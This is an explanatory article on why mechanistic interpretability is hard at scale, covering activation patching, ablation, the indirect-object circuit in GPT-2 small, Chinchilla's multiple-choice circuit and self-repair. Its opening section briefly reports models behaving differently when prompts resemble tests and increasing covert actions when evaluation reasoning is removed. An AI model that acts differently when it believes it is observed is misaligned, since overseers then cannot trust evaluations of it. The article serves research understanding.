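# Why mechanistic interpretability is hard at scale

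## What a circuit is and how patching tests one

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the network's weights, and nobody writes down the method the finished network uses to reach an answer. Researchers try to recover that method, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. They usually look for a *circuit*, a subset of the network's parts, with the connections between them, that produces one particular behaviour. Most of this work concerns large language models, which predict the next piece of a text. Nearly all of these models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017.

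People usually judge a language model by testing its behaviour, but *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives four reasons why this is not enough. Test questions leak into training data and inflate the scores. Two models can give identical answers by different computations, one of them a shortcut that breaks on unfamiliar inputs. A model may behave differently when a prompt resembles a test. And a score doesn't show how to remove one ability without affecting the rest. Test-like prompts already cause practical problems. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's output referred to being in a test too often for the results to be reliable. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which removing a model's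 explicit reasoning about evaluation could increase its covert actions. A circuit would, in principle, show which computation produced a good answer. Tests are still useful because, as *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) points out, they can reveal patterns that mechanistic research then investigates. Barez and colleagues consider the assumption that knowing how a system works makes it safer to be largely untested.

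### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model on which much of the early work took place, the list has 768 entries. This vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a running vector at each token position. The computation then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and both read the residual stream, compute something from it and add the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Its final value is just a sum:

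final stream = embedding + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + … + output of the last layer

After a rescaling step, a final matrix converts the sum into a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The model assigns a higher next-token probability to tokens with higher logits.

An *attention head* moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. One calculation sets how much the head draws on each position, and a separate one sets what it copies from there. Heads in the same layer work in parallel and their outputs add up, so a researcher can treat each head as a unit. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. An MLP layer doesn't move information between positions. It consists of *neurons*, hidden units that each output a single number, and typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

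The additive design makes experiments easy, because anyone with access to the weights can replace what one part adds to the stream and recompute everything downstream. It also causes trouble, because every later part can read what any earlier part has written, and the number of possible connections grows very fast with model size.

### Behaviour, component, feature, circuit

In this literature, a *behaviour* is something a model does that is narrow enough to measure over a set of similar prompts. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case, in which GPT-2 small was given unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", because John is the giver. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

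A *component* is any part of the network that one can intervene on separately, usually a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that the choice of component sets the resolution of the resulting explanation. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curved edge in an image. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In*, an early essay on image models, that features correspond to directions in the space of a layer's activations. A direction can correspond to one neuron or to a weighted mixture of many.

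The meaning of "circuit" has shifted since then. Olah and colleagues used it for a set of features and the weights that link them. Wang and colleagues use a coarser version, in which the nodes are components such as heads, and most later work on language models follows them. Definitions also vary in strictness. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a minimal subgraph that is both necessary and sufficient for its function. Few results meet that standard in practice. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that researchers typically test whether a collection of components is sufficient and don't claim to have found the smallest one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) complain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that "circuit" and "feature" stand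 for different quantities in different papers, which makes the results hard to compare.

### Patching, one step at a time

*Activation patching* means replacing a component's output on one prompt with its output on another and measuring the effect on the answer. The two prompts must differ in a controlled way. For example, if the intact prompt is the Mary and John sentence, the second prompt can change the giver: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John". Grammar and length stay the same, so the token positions line up.

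The usual measure is the *logit difference*, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found that the right name led by 3.56 on average in GPT-2 small. For round numbers, suppose the difference is +3 on the intact prompt and −3 on the altered one. The experiment then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the intact prompt and save the output of every component.
2. Run it on the altered prompt and record the logit difference, −3.
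3. Run the altered prompt again, but overwrite the output of one chosen head with the output saved in step 1. All later components recompute from the changed stream.
4. Record the new logit difference and compare.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put the result on a common scale:

effect = (patched − altered) / (intact − altered)

If the patched run gives −1.5, the effect is (−1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.25, so patching this head alone closes a quarter of the gap. A score of 0 means no change and 1 means full recovery. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that scores can fall outside this range when a patch overshoots the intact behaviour or pushes the model the other way. Researchers repeat the patched run for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small and average over many prompts (500 in Zhang and Nanda's experiments on this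 task).

A patch can only pick up components whose output differs between the two prompts. A head that merely raises the score of all names, because a name should come next, does the same thing in both runs and gets a score near zero. So the choice of second prompt decides what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to change the names, which for this sentence come out like this:

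| Names in the second prompt | What patching then traces |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | which name is the answer, and where it stands in the sentence |
| John and Mary … Mary | which name is the answer, with its place held fixed |
| Mary and John … Alice | whether a name occurs twice at all |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | everything that depends on the names |

They recommend narrow changes for exploring and wide ones for confirming a circuit.

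The logit difference is more useful here than the probability of "Mary" because it is close to a linear function of the residual stream, to which components add their outputs. A head that contributes +1 therefore scores about +1 whatever the other heads do. By contrast, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can also mislead. In the altered run, the logit for "John" is much higher than the logit for "Mary", so a patch that only damages the computation will lower "John" and look like a partial recovery of "Mary". Checking the two logits separately guards against this mistake.

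### Noising and denoising

The steps above, called *denoising*, restore one component of the altered run to test whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. In *noising*, researchers run the intact prompt, overwrite one component with its output from the altered prompt, and see whether the behaviour breaks. This tests whether the component is necessary.

Noising and denoising can identify different components. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with an imaginary circuit in which A and B both feed C, and only C affects the output. If C needs both A and B, noising any of the three breaks the behaviour, but denoising A or B alone doesn't restore it because the other input is still wrong. If C needs only one of them, denoising either one restores the behaviour, and noising either one alone does no visible harm. Real transformers contain either-or arrangements like this, including backup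 heads that take over when another head fails (self-repair), so a noising experiment alone can miss heads that matter.

Denoising can miss necessary components earlier in a circuit. In another of their toy examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a later neuron that combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's saved output fully restores the answer, because that output already reflects everything that came before. Noising would show that the head is also necessary.

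Both kinds of experiment usually change one component at a time, so the measured effects may not hold when two components change together. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculate how much this leaves undetermined. Suppose the answer depends on the outputs of two components through a cubic formula, and one component feeds the other linearly. The formula has 10 coefficients, but single patches can determine only 7 independent combinations of them. With five components, they determine 16 out of 56. This result assumes idealised connections, and the gap may matter less in a trained network. Kadu and colleagues also measured the joint effect for one connection between two heads of the Mary and John circuit. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. The finding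 held on 24 new prompts, but they call it exploratory because their comparison with control heads is unresolved. It also covers only one connection in a small model.

In the terms of Joshi and colleagues, a positive result therefore shows that intervening at this place changes the behaviour on the prompts tested. It does not show that the place is *the* mechanism, or that the effect will hold on other kinds of prompt.

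### Ablation

*Ablation* asks what happens when a component contributes nothing. The difficulty is what to count as nothing, and three answers are common:

- *Zero ablation* sets the component's output to zero.
- *Mean ablation* sets it to the component's average output over some set of prompts.
- *Resample ablation* sets it to the output on a different prompt, which makes it the same operation as noising.

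Setting a head's output to zero often removes more than the information being tested. The head may add a large constant vector on every prompt, plus a small varying part that carries the name, and later components may rely on the constant. Zeroing the output removes both, so the resulting damage is weak evidence about the head's role in carrying the name. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names. Averages over ordinary task sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which is a clue to the answer. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, keeps zero ablation for cases with no contrasting prompt, with a warning that it puts the network outside its normal range by construction.

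Random noise raises the same worry. Some early patching studies made the altered run by adding noise to the embeddings of the key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping the words for similar ones. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model, the MLP layers that seemed to matter for recalling facts stood out two to five times as sharply with noise as with swapped words. In GPT-2 small, noise made a head that helps with the Mary and John task look harmful. They suspect that noise disrupts the network's normal workings, though they call their evidence tentative. They recommend swapping words instead. The choice of replacement still affects results. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists it, along with the measure and the reference set of prompts, among the decisions that papers often leave implicit.

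### Where large models cause trouble

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what the parts do, and checking the description. Each step is difficult in large models. The parts are hard to find because a behaviour is spread over many layers and heads, so no short list of components accounts for it. They are hard to describe because a single component often takes part in many circuits, and an account of its role in one leaves out the others. The description is hard to check because confirming even one circuit takes long manual work with patching and ablation, which is part of what van Duijn and colleagues call the "interpretability labor bottleneck".

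## Establishing one circuit, in GPT-2 small and in a 70-billion-parameter model

Researchers traced the early circuits in language models by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps these studies shared. Researchers first chose a behaviour, a set of prompts that brings it out and a number that measures it. They then decided how finely to divide the network, for instance into heads and MLP layers or into single neurons. Finally, they ran repeated patching experiments to remove every component and connection the behaviour didn't need. They usually repeated these steps with slightly different prompts or finer divisions before working out what each remaining part does. Conmy and colleagues call the reliance on manual inspection a major obstacle to work on larger models.

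Two studies illustrate what the procedure can achieve. One, from 2022, explains how GPT-2 small does the Mary and John task. The other, from 2023, examines how Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, answers multiple-choice questions. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small.

### Choosing the task

Wang and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, chose the Mary and John task (indirect object identification, or IOI) largely because they expected to be able to explain it. In their companion post, *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object identification*, they call this approach "streetlight interpretability" because it only covers behaviours that are already easy to see. A few discrete steps are enough to find the right name, and the team argues that such a task is more likely than a loose habit of word choice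 to depend on distinct components and to use one circuit for all prompts. They suspect that most of what a language model does comes from a mass of small correlations spread over many parts. Explaining this task is therefore weak evidence that the rest can be explained, and they concede that the task is probably unrepresentative.

They built the prompts from 15 sentence templates, 100 first names and a short list of places and objects, all one token long so that positions would line up. They used the logit difference as the measure. They searched only the attention heads, because only heads can move the name from the start of the sentence to the end, and left the MLPs running as usual.

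In earlier versions of the work, they mistakenly used averages over ordinary task sentences as the baseline for ablation. Those averages still indicated that a name was repeated, so the heads that detect the repetition seemed to matter little. They later switched the baseline to sentences with three different names.

### Path patching

Activation patching measures everything that follows from a change to one head. If a head in layer 5 affects the answer, it may write to the output directly or feed another head in layer 9, and the patch doesn't distinguish between these routes. Wang and colleagues developed *path patching* to test one connection at a time. The connection runs from a sender, which is a head, to a receiver, which is either the final residual stream or an input of a later head. For the Mary and John sentence, it works like this:

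1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". Save the output of every head in both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again. Replace the sender's output with the one from the second sentence, and hold every other head at its original output.
3. Record the value that the receiver would take in this run.
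4. Run the original sentence one last time, set only the receiver to the recorded value, and let everything after it recompute.
5. Record the change in the logit difference, and average it over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

Step 2 blocks all routes through other heads, so a large drop in step 5 means that this connection carries information the task needs. But the MLPs still recompute their outputs, so a "direct" connection can pass through them.

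### Working back from the output

Wang and colleagues started with the final residual stream as the receiver and tried every head as the sender. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused a big drop, where 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero. Wang and colleagues then looked at which earlier tokens these three heads *attend* to, or draw on. From the final word "to", the heads gave on average 59% of their attention to "Mary". To check that the heads copy names, Wang and colleagues passed many names through the heads' copying matrices and converted the results to logits. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads *name movers*.

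Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names in the same way but lower the score of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging reduces the loss from confident mistakes.

They then had to explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" and mostly ignore "John". A head computes a *query* at the current position and a *key* at each earlier one, and it attends most where the two match best. Using path patching with the name movers' queries as the receiver, they found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that attend from "to" back to the second "John". When Wang and colleagues patched all four connections together, the name movers shifted some attention from "Mary" to the first "John". They called these four heads *S-inhibition heads*, after the subject of the sentence (S), whose name the heads suppress.

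The S-inhibition heads turned out to send two signals, one about which name is repeated and one about where it first stood. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in outputs from sentences that changed the name, the position or both. A simple sum fits the six results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here "position" is 1 when the signal is intact and −1 when it is reversed, and "name" is 1 when intact, 0 when random and −1 when reversed. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model then preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The average error of the fit is 7% of the original logit difference. Position matters more than twice as much as the name, so these heads mainly pass on a position in the sentence.

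Path patching one step further back revealed four heads that supply this pointer. Two attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two attend to the word after the first "John", as *induction heads* do. An induction head continues repeated sequences. After "A B … A", it attends to B and raises its score. It depends on other heads that copy information about each token to the position after it. In this circuit, the induction heads' output serves as a location, which differs from the role researchers first described.

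Adding some weaker members of these groups gives 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | copy information about "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | register at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 4 | supply the same information by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | turn the name movers away from "John" |
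| Name movers | 3 | copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | copy the name when the name movers are missing |

Together, the heads find the names so far, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. It is less clear exactly which heads belong to the circuit. Wang and colleagues counted 28 in an earlier workshop version of the paper, and they describe their choice of the eight backup heads as arbitrary.

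### How well the circuit passed its tests

Wang and colleagues scored the circuit on three criteria. One of them, *faithfulness*, measures how closely the circuit matches the whole model when everything outside the circuit is mean-ablated. The whole model's average logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87% of the behaviour.

*Completeness* means that removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model does similar damage to both. If the circuit lacks a part that the model uses, the model will perform better than the circuit after the removal. The circuit and the model stayed close when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or a whole class at once. But when they searched for the sets that would produce the biggest mismatch, they found some with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the behaviour itself. These sets mixed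 heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't say what the circuit was missing.

*Minimality* means that every head in the circuit contributes to the result. Each of the 26 heads changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference once certain other heads were removed.

A good faithfulness score establishes little by itself. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit of 13 of the 26 heads, leaving out the backup heads, the negative name movers and the weaker members of other classes. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the whole model's, closer than the full circuit's. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, but the targeted search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. The faithfulness score also compares averages, so errors on single prompts can cancel. A circuit whose logit difference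 is 1 too high on half the prompts and 1 too low on the other half gets a perfect score. The companion post reports that the logit difference varies by about 40% from prompt to prompt, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. They think the model probably uses slightly different circuits for different templates, and that they found the most active one.

Variengien, a co-author, later ran a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other sentences wherever the proposed explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. The circuit kept 50% of the logit difference when information could pass freely through the MLPs between its heads, but only 22% when information had to pass between the heads almost entirely by direct connections. The list of heads therefore has better support than the account of how they are connected.

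The MLPs are the biggest gap in the explanation. Removing any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but removing all the layers after the first together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, which means the model favored the wrong name. Wang and colleagues didn't investigate why. They also couldn't explain what makes the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", and they didn't study the rescaling steps between layers.

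The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, a prompt that repeats both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John hands something over. The model then scored the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. One of the researchers came up with the idea in about an hour, though they admit that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

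The paper has five authors, who don't report how many hours they spent in total. They say they left out several checks for lack of time, including examining the weights of the duplicate-token heads to see whether these really detect matching tokens. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the paper, and Ryan Greenblatt say that Redwood had around 20 people in mid-2022, counting interns, but they don't say how many worked on this project. Shlegeris recalls growing much more sceptical of mechanistic interpretability by December of that year. Greenblatt adds that the literature had given them an inflated idea of how much researchers understood.

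### The same tools on Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied these methods to Chinchilla, which has 80 layers of 64 attention heads, or 5,120 in all. They took their prompts from six MMLU topics on which the model does well. MMLU is a benchmark of about 16,000 questions, each with four answers labelled A to D.

Lieberum and colleagues needed a large model for this task. When they scored answers by letter, the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla got 26% right, about the same as guessing, and the 70-billion version got 68%. The smaller model did somewhat better when they scored it on the text of the answers, so it seemed to have some of the knowledge but to lack the ability to match an answer to its letter. They set out to explain that matching step and did not try to explain how the model works out which answer is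 correct.

They began with *logit attribution*, which takes advantage of the fact that the final residual stream is a sum. Multiplying one component's output by the final matrix shows how much that component adds to each letter's logit directly, apart from anything it does through later components. They then subtracted the average over the four letters:

net effect = effect on the correct letter − average effect on A, B, C and D

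For example, a head that adds 2.0 to the correct letter and 0.4 to each of the other three has an average effect of 0.8 and a net effect of 1.2. Subtracting the average removes components that merely raise all four letters because a letter should come next. One run of the model gives the net effect of every component, so the method takes little compute even in a very large model.

Averaged over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Lieberum and colleagues then checked the set by activation patching. They ran the model on one question and inserted the outputs of all 45 components from a question with a different correct letter. This recovered most of the model's accuracy on the second question. But these components sit near the end of the computation, so the result confirms that the answer passes through them but gives little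 information about how the model arrived at it.

Patching the 45 components one at a time gave more confusing results. The two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and nearly all of the components seemed to hurt performance when the correct letter was B. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for either result. Backup behaviour like that in GPT-2 small may have distorted the measurements. The researchers had planned to use total effects to remove false positives from the list, but dropped the idea.

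The 32 heads fall into four rough groups, distinguished partly by their attention patterns. *Correct-letter heads* attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the correct answer and raise the score of that letter. A second group spreads its attention evenly over the labels, and a third attends mostly to one fixed letter whatever the answer is. The fourth group, in the late layers, seems to amplify information that is already there. Many of the 13 MLP layers also favour one or two particular letters. Chinchilla's general skill at these questions therefore appears to come from both parts that follow a general rule and parts that don't.

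In preliminary work, Lieberum and colleagues traced the circuit one step further back from the correct-letter heads. They found heads they call content gatherers, above all head 18 of layer 24, which attend to the text of the correct answer and affect where the correct-letter heads attend. They also drew a diagram of the wider circuit but stress that they didn't validate all of it.

### Three dimensions, and what happened with new labels

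Wang and colleagues mostly studied which heads matter and how they connect. Lieberum and colleagues also wanted to know what information the correct-letter heads use, precisely enough to predict the heads' behaviour on other prompts. They collected the heads' queries and keys on 1,024 questions, subtracted the averages and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

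Three directions captured roughly 65 to 80% of the variation in queries and keys, which have 128 dimensions per head in Chinchilla. Patching in attention computed from the three-dimensional versions worked as well as using the full versions. In these three dimensions, the keys for the four labels formed separate clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries for each correct answer pointed towards the matching cluster. Four evenly spaced points need exactly three dimensions, so the compression shows that the heads distinguish the four labels, but not which property they use to do so.

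The obvious candidate was position in the list, such as "second item". If that were the whole story, the heads should work equally well with other labels, so Lieberum and colleagues changed the prompts and repeated the patching:

- Changing the punctuation between the options, or leaving out the introductory sentence, made no significant difference.
- With random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P, the compressed attention recovered only a third to a half of the loss.
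- With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the correct-letter heads seemed to play no part.

The queries and keys for random letters still pointed in roughly the right directions, but their magnitudes were smaller. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that the three dimensions hold a mixture of a general "nth item" feature and something specific to the letters A to D.

They also tried to write the heads' operation as a short program, with variables named for item numbers and token identities. They describe these names as correct only to a first approximation. The program can't be used to predict how the heads would treat a list labelled 1, 2, C, D, because that depends on the exact geometry of the vectors, which the variable names leave out.

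The paper has seven authors, and its statement of contributions says Tom Lieberum did most of the experiments. János Kramár extensively redesigned the code for large models, and two other colleagues helped the team connect to DeepMind's systems. Lieberum and colleagues call the manual work of finding and classifying components very labour-intensive and urge others to automate it.

### Comparing the two cases

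| | GPT-2 small (Wang and colleagues) | Chinchilla (Lieberum and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What they explained | the route from the repeated name to the output, through heads only | mainly the last stage, from the correct answer to its letter |
| Range of prompts | 15 templates with random names, plus sentences that repeat both names | six exam topics, plus changed labels and formats |
| Test of the whole set | ablate everything else: 87% of the logit difference remains | insert all 45 components: most of the accuracy returns |
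| What they left out | the MLPs and the attention of the S-inhibition heads | how the model finds the answer, most earlier components and the neurons inside MLPs |

The two test results are not comparable. Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit could work alone, with the rest of the network removed. The test in Chinchilla was much less demanding because the rest of the network stayed in place. However, Lieberum and colleagues gave their description of individual heads a harder test by changing the prompts they had used to develop it.

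Logit attribution, attention patterns and patching could still be used on 5,120 heads, and they led to a manageable list of components. But the list covers only the end of the computation, and the description of its most important heads no longer held when the labels changed. These limits appeared even on a favourable task, which Lieberum and colleagues chose partly because it is algorithmic, like the tasks on which circuit analysis had worked before.

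### Later work on both cases

Later studies have found that GPT-2 small is less consistent on the indirect-object task than the original averages suggest. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* (ronakrm, 2024) tested the model on all 9 million sentences that fit one family of the original templates and found that it fails for a noticeable share of the names, including "Lisa". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) found that performance also depends on the object. On its 300 prompts, the model failed 93.3% of the time when the object was "the keys" and 7.5% of the time with the other seven objects. Overall, the model produced exactly the right name as its next word in 79.7% of cases. Wang and colleagues' figure of 99.3% is compatible with this result because they only measured whether the right name scored above the wrong one. Their circuit explains how the model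 chooses between two names, but not whether it will produce a name at all.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, went back to sentences that repeat both names. Their version puts the words "Mary was happy" between the trip to the store and John's gift. Discarding repeated names leaves nothing here, so a circuit that follows the three-step method should fail. They measured the logit difference of the whole model and of the original circuit alone:

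| Mentions of "Mary" | Whole model | Circuit alone | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did better than the full model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test, which runs the circuit alone by ablating every path outside it. In the original circuit, the second "John" is the only token with a path through the duplicate-token and induction heads to the end of the sentence. The ablation therefore blocks any signal that "Mary" is also repeated, so the S-inhibition heads can suppress only "John", which happens to be the correct name to suppress. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

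When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on these sentences, they found all the original heads again, with extra connections from the added words. The overlap in connections was 92% for two mentions of "Mary" and 85% for three. So the heads generalise well beyond the original prompts, but the three-step method doesn't fully describe what they do.

Results in other models are mixed. Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and again found a small set of heads that write to the output, though not all of them attend to the names. In Nanda's *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang's co-author Arthur Conmy notes that GPT-Neo, which is the same size as GPT-2 small, does the task through a combination of MLPs, while a family of models trained at Stanford all seem to do it the same way as each other. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across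 Training and Scale* (2024) is more optimistic about carrying findings from one model size to another, but leaves more complex circuits for others to check. An exact list of heads is unlikely to transfer between models, and even the type of component that performs the task can evidently change.

The indirect-object circuit has also become a standard reference for checking the results of automated methods. Conmy and colleagues' program recovered part of it, and AI agents have since repeated the analysis. The second study was much harder for outsiders to follow up because Chinchilla was an internal DeepMind model. Later work has used the study's task more than its circuit. Researchers now use multiple-choice questions, alongside the indirect-object sentences, to compare methods of finding circuits in other models.

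## Locating a behaviour that is spread over many layers and heads

Researchers usually patch one component at a time and rank the components by the size of the effect. This works well if a few components produce the behaviour and the effect of each doesn't depend on the others. In large models, behaviours often spread in ways that break these conditions:

| Kind of spread | How patching one component at a time misleads |
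|---|---|
| Many components each contribute a little | Each effect is too small to notice, though together they matter |
| A backup takes over when another component fails | Both the component and its backup look unimportant |
| Several layers build up the same fact | Restoring a block of layers works, but doesn't show how the fact is divided among them |
| Earlier tokens carry part of the computation | A patch at the answer finds only the last step |

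### Many small contributions

Suppose 60 heads each add 0.05 to the logit difference. Together they contribute 3 logits, but a researcher who patches them one at a time and keeps only effects above 0.1 will miss them all. Adding up the small effects doesn't solve the problem, because a head's effect can depend on what the rest of the network is doing.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show how large this change can be in the Mary and John task. They patched whole groups of heads in GPT-2 small with outputs from sentences containing three unrelated names, and averaged over 1,000 pairs of sentences:

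| Heads patched | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

If the effects added up, the last figure would be 6.19. Instead, patching every head lowered the logit difference less than patching the circuit alone, and this was true of 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The contribution of the 118 outside heads therefore can't be given as a single number, because they raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by about 1.08 when the circuit is patched.

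### Backup heads and self-repair

Backup heads cause a more severe form of the same problem. Suppose a *primary* head adds 3 to the logit difference. Its *backup* adds nothing while the primary works, but adds 2.5 once a researcher patches the primary.

| Intervention | Logit difference | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | |
| Patch the backup | 3 | 0 |
| Patch the primary | 2.5 | 0.5 |
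| Patch both | 0 | 3 |
| Patch the primary and hold the backup at its original output | 0 | 3 |

Patching the two heads one at a time seems to explain only 0.5 of the 3 logits. The missing 2.5 is due to *self-repair*, in which the backup head compensates for the patched one. Patching both heads together or freezing the backup reveals the full effect, but researchers must first know which head is the backup.

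Wang and colleagues came across self-repair in GPT-2 small when they removed all three name movers at once to check for similar heads they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%, which surprised them. They repeated path patching on the damaged model, found other heads writing names to the output, and called the eight strongest *backup name movers*. Only four of the eight closely resemble the name movers, while two copy both names equally and two mainly copy "John", the wrong answer.

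In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) later measured how much the backup heads compensate when the name movers are removed. On their prompts, removing the three name movers cut the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also froze the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The backups' response was therefore hiding about two thirds of the damage that this test can reveal.

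Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair was caused by *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training and so favours networks that can cope with losing some of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues showed in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that self-repair can arise without dropout. They studied a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla that DeepMind had trained without it, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and compared two measures of the layer's importance. Its *direct effect* is what it adds directly to the answer's logit, and its *total effect* is how far the logit falls when the layer is ablated and everything after it is recomputed.

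For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablating a layer should also disrupt later layers that depend on it. McGrath and colleagues found two reasons. A later attention layer often increased its contribution, which they named the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less once it had fallen. In the middle layers, the two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer that directly adds 3 logits would show a total effect of 0.9. The link between damage and compensation was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where the compensation explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes.

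Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary training text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B, a small open model. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

In the example above, the self-repair is −0.5 − (−3) = 2.5. Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens there was almost none, and for others the repair overshot, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Researchers therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every measured effect by a fixed factor.

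Some of the repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup component. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so this division enlarges whatever is left, including other components' support for the right token. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they call this a rough guide. The effect also depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, rescaling amplified the remaining logits 91% of the time with resample ablation and every time with zero ablation.

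Another part of the repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output. If a neuron removes 0.7 of every logit that a head adds, ablating the head also removes the cancellation, so the net loss is only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. But the neurons involved vary by prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers of a given head on more than 16% of tokens.

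### Is self-repair a real part of the mechanism?

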